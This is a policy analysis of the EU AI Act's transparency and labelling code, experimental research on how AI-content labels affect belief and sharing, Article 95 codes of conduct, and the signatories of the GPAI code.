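Labelling rules are harder to apply to satire once it leaves its original setting. Suppose a comedy programme shows an AI-made clip of a politician and discloses this in its opening titles, and a viewer then posts a twenty-second excerpt without explanation. The programme has probably met its duty, because a deployer does not have to consider onward sharing beyond its reasonably foreseeable audience. The requirement to repeat labels in videos is partly meant for clips like this, but Commitment 3 does not clearly extend it to satire.

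The viewer has no duty if the post is private. A news site that reposts the clip without using AI is not a deployer either, though media law or professional rules may require it to explain what the clip is. Only a professional who altered the clip with AI would have a new duty under Article 50(4), which would probably require a full label without the comic setting. The most deceptive version of the clip may therefore circulate unlabelled without breaching the AI Act. The programme could prevent much of this by keeping the letters "AI" in the picture throughout.

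### What labels do to belief and engagement

The label is meant only to show the origin of content, but in experiments people often also treat it as a sign of whether the content is trustworthy.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people, half in the EU and half in the United States, to judge news posts with pictures. The claims were either true or false, and the pictures were either AI-generated or made by humans. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw labels with some errors.

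Labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI images. But they also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made images. The effects were small. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images in 84.9% of cases when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. To measure how well people told true claims from false ones overall, the researchers used

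d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of true claims a person rated as true, F is the share of false claims they rated as true, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone who guesses scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made people slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones.

Unlabelled AI fakes seem likely to gain credibility, but this is less certain because the clearest result concerned false claims with human-made pictures. People in the faulty-label group, who saw some AI images without labels, were worse at rejecting false claims with AI images than people who saw only correct labels. AlgoSoc, a group of researchers who made written submissions to the code's working group on labelling, had warned that people may take a missing label to mean that a human made the content.

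*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested several labels in two experiments on 7,579 Americans, using only misleading AI images. The labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief by only 0.14 in the first experiment, while a label that also warned that the image could mislead people reduced it by 0.34 in the second. The plain label had no significant effect in either experiment on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. The EU icon resembles the plain label, so it may make people somewhat more sceptical but do little to slow the spread of a fake.

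Evidence from real platforms is mixed on whether labelled AI content gets less engagement. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok, but creators had chosen to add nearly all of the labels, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite other studies in which engagement fell, which would give creators a reason to leave labels off.

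Studies conflict on whether labelling text as AI-generated changes how readers judge it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on a representative sample of UK adults, found that AI labels made information seem less accurate. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies, which shifted their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labels did not significantly change this shift, the arguments' perceived accuracy or readers' willingness to share them. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, so doubt about the labels does not explain the result. There is little research on news. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review, covers ten studies of disclosure, few of which isolate the effect of the label.

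A label may also not fully undo the impression a video makes. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe. Participants then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). In the second of three experiments, with 275 people, the average rating was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 after a warning that this particular video was fake. A control group, which could not hear the incriminating words, averaged −0.29. The warning removed a little under two thirds of the video's effect.

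Even participants who believed the warning were influenced, although the fictional setting may have led some to treat the confession as part of the story. When the same warning wrongly appeared before a genuine video, the average was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without the warning. In a third experiment with a different video, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. False labels may therefore discredit real footage, which is a reason for deployers to correct them quickly.

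### Google's objection and the common icon

Massin raised a different concern when Google signed the code. She argued that people will find it harder to get the clear context they need if overlapping AI labels and legal notices flood the internet.

Labels already overlap in some cases. Rijsbosch and colleagues found 31 posts with a visible AI sign in the picture itself, and 25 of these also had a platform label or a mention of AI in the caption. Missing labels were the bigger problem. Only 14 of the 43 deepfakes they found with search terms such as "war" and "flood" had a platform label. These figures do not measure compliance with the AI Act, since many of the posts may have been private or older than the labelling duty.

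The code addresses the confusion with a common design. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage platforms to offer the EU icon or an equivalent in their upload tools, and Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that guidance under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, should recommend it too. If deployers and platforms used the same icon, one label could replace several. The icon would not reduce the amount of content that needs a label, though. Its user tests covered noticeability, understanding and trust, but not whether people became better at telling true claims from false ones.

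## Codes of conduct under Article 95, and how the Act's three kinds of code compare

The transparency code helps organisations meet duties that the law already imposes on them. Most AI systems are subject to few such duties, including programs that suggest films or sort a warehouse's orders, which are neither banned nor high-risk. Under *Article 95* of the EU AI Act, organisations can take on extra requirements by adopting a code of conduct. The EU's data protection law uses the same name for codes that companies can use to help show that they meet binding duties, but an Article 95 code does not have that function.

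### What Article 95 covers

Paragraph 1 is about AI systems that are not high-risk. The AI Office and the member states must encourage and facilitate codes that apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to these systems. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act contains the requirements:

- a risk management system that runs throughout the AI system's life
- relevant, representative data that the provider has checked for bias
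- technical documentation
- automatic logs of what the system does
- clear instructions and information for deployers
- human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Whoever writes a code can choose among these, taking into account available technical solutions and good industry practice. The code does not have to include the procedures that go with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as the formal conformity assessment before a product goes on sale.

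A company that adopted such a code today would be applying the requirements before they become binding on the providers of high-risk systems they were written for. Uuk notes that those providers have until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The company would also have little technical guidance. The Council of the EU acknowledged in its text on the AI omnibus that standards for high-risk systems were late and that the delay had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

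Paragraph 2 is broader, because its codes can cover any AI system, including high-risk ones, and deployers can adopt them as well as providers. The suggested topics are the EU's ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI, environmental impact, AI literacy, inclusive and diverse design, and effects on vulnerable people, including accessibility and gender equality. These codes need clear objectives and key performance indicators, which are figures that show whether an organisation is meeting those objectives. A publisher could meet this requirement by promising to train 90% of its editors by June, but not by promising to "use AI responsibly".

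Under paragraph 3, a provider or deployer can write a code for itself. Trade associations can also write codes, with or without civil society groups and academics. A code can cover several systems with similar purposes. Paragraph 4 requires the AI Office and the member states to consider the needs of small firms when they promote codes, and the AI omnibus extended this requirement to small mid-caps.

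### A worked example

Suppose an online clothes shop uses AI to recommend products. This use is not on the Act's high-risk list, so the shop could adopt human oversight under paragraph 1 and an energy target under paragraph 2.

For human oversight, the shop would describe the system and its purpose and name the people responsible. Under the high-risk rules, overseers should understand a system's limits and be able to override or stop it. The shop might therefore train two members of staff, let them remove any recommendation, and give them a switch that replaces the AI's suggestions with a list of bestsellers. It could also promise to deal with 95% of complaints about recommendations within two working days.

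The energy target needs a baseline. If the system makes 50 million recommendations a month and uses 2,000 kilowatt-hours, it uses 40 watt-hours per thousand recommendations. The shop might aim to cut that to 30 within a year. But if its traffic doubled in that time, it could hit the target and still use 3,000 kilowatt-hours a month, 50% more than it uses now. A more careful code would also limit total energy use.

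No authority would check any of this under the AI Act. Article 95 mentions "related governance mechanisms" but leaves their design to whoever writes the code, so the shop could hire an auditor, ask its trade association or check its own compliance. If it missed both targets, a market surveillance authority would have no breach to pursue.

Consumer law might still apply. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader that advertises that it follows a code may be misleading consumers if it breaks a firm and verifiable commitment in the code and this influences what they buy. The measurable targets that paragraph 2 calls for would make such a case easier to prove, which gives a cautious company a reason not to write a code.

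### What exists so far

Two web searches in December 2026 found no code drawn up under Article 95. They did not cover news archives or the member states' own initiatives, so a national or industry code may exist. The Act sets no deadline for these codes, whereas it required the code of practice for general-purpose AI models (the GPAI code) by 2 May 2025. Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate the effect of voluntary codes of conduct by 2 August 2028 and every three years thereafter.

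The closest comparison is the AI Pact, a Commission programme that helps organisations prepare for the Act. Companies can sign pledges that are not legally binding, which the AI Office drafted and revised after comments from participants. Each company promises at least to adopt an AI governance strategy, identify systems likely to count as high-risk, and promote AI literacy among its staff.

When the first companies signed in September 2024, about 700 had shown interest, according to Euronews (2024). More than 230 have now signed, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the European Commission's list does not include Meta, Apple, Anthropic or Mistral. Over half of the signatories made further pledges, for example on human oversight and labelling deepfakes.

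The European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements* reports that all pledgers have started internal processes to meet the three core commitments. This is weak evidence of change, because a company can start a process without finishing it and the Commission invited pledgers to report on their own progress. The Pact is also a poor guide to demand for Article 95 codes, because its pledgers were preparing for duties that many of them would soon face anyway, while an Article 95 code contains commitments that the Act may never require.

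### The GPAI code and how it compares

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide range of tasks. Their providers must generally document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that the models could cause. The GPAI code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

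The idea for the code came from governments that wanted fewer binding rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed "un-tested norms" for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The final Act combined binding duties for providers with a voluntary code that explains how to meet them.

The AI Office appointed 13 unpaid independent experts to write the code. It received 427 responses to its opening consultation, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting. The experts published three drafts before the final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The AI Office later used much the same process for the transparency code.

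| | GPAI code | Transparency code | Article 95 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty behind the code | Articles 53 and 55: documentation, copyright, systemic risk | Article 50(2), (4) and (5): marking and labelling | None |
| Who writes it | 13 independent experts, in a process run by the AI Office | Six independent experts, in a process run by the AI Office | Providers, deployers or their associations |
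| Official assessment | Adequate (August 2025) | Adequate (July 2026) | None |
| Who enforces the duty | AI Office | AI Office or national authorities | Nobody under the Act; the code may name its own checker |
| Benefit of signing | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance; less paperwork | Enforcement focuses on adherence to the code | Reputation; practice with the high-risk requirements |
| Uptake | 26 first signatories | 266 organisations by 18 November 2026 | No code found |

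The GPAI duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the Office is using the code to assess even companies that rejected it.

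Signatories of the GPAI code also meet in a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that helps them apply the code consistently. In July 2026 they discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which might let a company release a riskier model because a competitor has already done so. According to Uuk, the Office replied that companies could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. Such discussions can affect what a commitment means in practice without changing its text. The European Commission planned two similar task forces for the transparency code in September 2026, but searches found no report of their launch.

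### Who signed and who did not

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the transparency code, up from about 190 at the end of July. The provider section had 103 signatories and the deployer section 219, so 56 had signed both. Most of the best-known AI companies have signed the provider section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployer section's signatories are more varied and include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the European Court of Auditors, Lithuanian news sites and many small marketing firms. Amazon, Apple, xAI, TikTok and Adobe were not on the November list, though they may still mark or label content.

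The GPAI code has far fewer signatories, but the duties it covers also apply to far fewer companies. Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* that the first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI. By contrast, a great many businesses and public bodies could publish a deepfake or an AI-written article, so 219 deployers are a very small share of those that may need to label something.

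By September 2026 the Commission's list for the GPAI code had 21 names. The Commission gave no reason for the drop, though its *General FAQ* says signatories may withdraw at any time. The list mentioned xAI separately because it had signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the GPAI code in July 2025 and signed the transparency code a year later. Kroet and Hess report in *Meta won’t sign EU’s AI Code, but who will?* that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the GPAI code created legal uncertainty and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta said it signed the transparency code because it fitted work already under way. Reinisch notes in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Meta announced its approach to labelling AI content in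 February 2024 and belongs to the coalition behind C2PA. He also shares Google's worry about too many labels.

These explanations are compatible. The transparency code mostly commits Meta to extending what it already does, while the GPAI code covers how a company trains its models and decides whether they are safe to release. Timing may have mattered too, although Meta has not said so. It refused the GPAI code when fines were still a year away, but signed the transparency code just before the duties took effect. Amazon signed the GPAI code but, as of November, had not signed the transparency code.

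Gry Hasselbalch, a scholar of AI ethics who contributed to the EU's ethical guidelines, told Kroet and Hess that signing the GPAI code was "just a formality", because every provider has to follow the Act anyway. The duties are the same either way, but companies that don't sign have to do more to show that they comply.

### Arguments for and against co-regulation

Supporters of co-regulation argue that AI changes too quickly for legislation to keep up, and the Act's history supports them. The Commission's 2021 proposal included a duty to disclose deepfakes but no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and legislators added most of the rules on generative AI late in the negotiations. If they had written technical details into the law, they would have needed another law to change them. The AI Office plans to review the GPAI code at least every two years.

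Critics reply that haste produces bad rules. The Act allowed only nine months for the GPAI code, and each draft had a different structure from the one before. The final text had three separately written chapters, and it was unclear whether a company could sign only some of them. The Commission accepted xAI's partial signature, although the Act expressly provides only for a different case, in which providers of less advanced models leave out the safety chapter.

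European standardisation bodies were late with the standards for high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the requirements themselves. Codes have so far arrived faster than standards, but nobody has yet shown that they are easier to update. Signatories of the GPAI code would have to sign again if it were revised, so a company that disliked the changes could refuse.

Another argument for co-regulation is that developers know their technology best. Officials alone would have struggled to set the 200-token threshold for text watermarks, for example, which the drafters discussed with major providers. However, companies that help write their own rules may push for weak ones. Providers had special workshops with the experts who drafted the GPAI code, while other participants mostly had to rely on written comments and large meetings where few people could speak. Rightsholders were among the strongest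 critics of the process because they feared more copyright violations.

When the GPAI code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs," according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Supporters could cite this as proof that the code is practical, but critics could also cite it as proof that industry got what it wanted.

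Industry did not get everything it wanted. The experts did not need consensus and adopted some rules over participants' objections. Meta refused to sign, and Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Companies could still influence the text without a vote, because the code would have been of little use to the Commission if no major provider signed it. Special access for providers is easier to defend on technical feasibility than on questions such as how much risk the public should accept.

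Supporters also argue that official assessment protects the public interest, since companies cannot rely on a code until public bodies have found it adequate. The objection is that nobody is clearly accountable for the result, because experts wrote the GPAI code, providers decided whether to sign it, and the Commission and the AI Board approved it. There was no formal vote. The experts had to promise not to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission, which makes it hard for outsiders to trace who influenced a particular rule.

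However, the Commission and the member states approved the text, and voters and parliaments can hold them responsible for that. The omnibus has made responsibility somewhat clearer by giving the Commission the final assessment of transparency codes. That assessment only establishes whether a code's text is adequate, not whether companies do what they have signed.

Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue in an open letter that, for the most advanced models, the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They say the EU needs the capacity to check claims such as those about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the Commission to enforce both the Act and the GPAI code in full, with fines and market bans if necessary. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan,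 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, so it does not rely entirely on what companies volunteer.

### Whether voluntary codes need a binding duty

The Act's use of co-regulation has spread from general-purpose models to AI-generated content. In both areas companies already had a duty, and signing a code offered an easier way to show they were meeting it. Article 95 offers no comparable benefit, and there appears to be no code under it. The AI Pact attracted companies without imposing a legal duty, but its pledges were modest and prepared them for upcoming rules.

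This pattern suggests that voluntary codes under the Act work mainly when backed by a binding duty. The evidence is still thin, because Article 95 codes would draw on high-risk requirements not yet in force and standards not yet ready. Once providers of high-risk systems have to comply, other companies could copy their methods at lower cost, and customers might start to ask for the same safeguards. If Article 95 codes are still rare after that, the lack of standards will no longer explain it.
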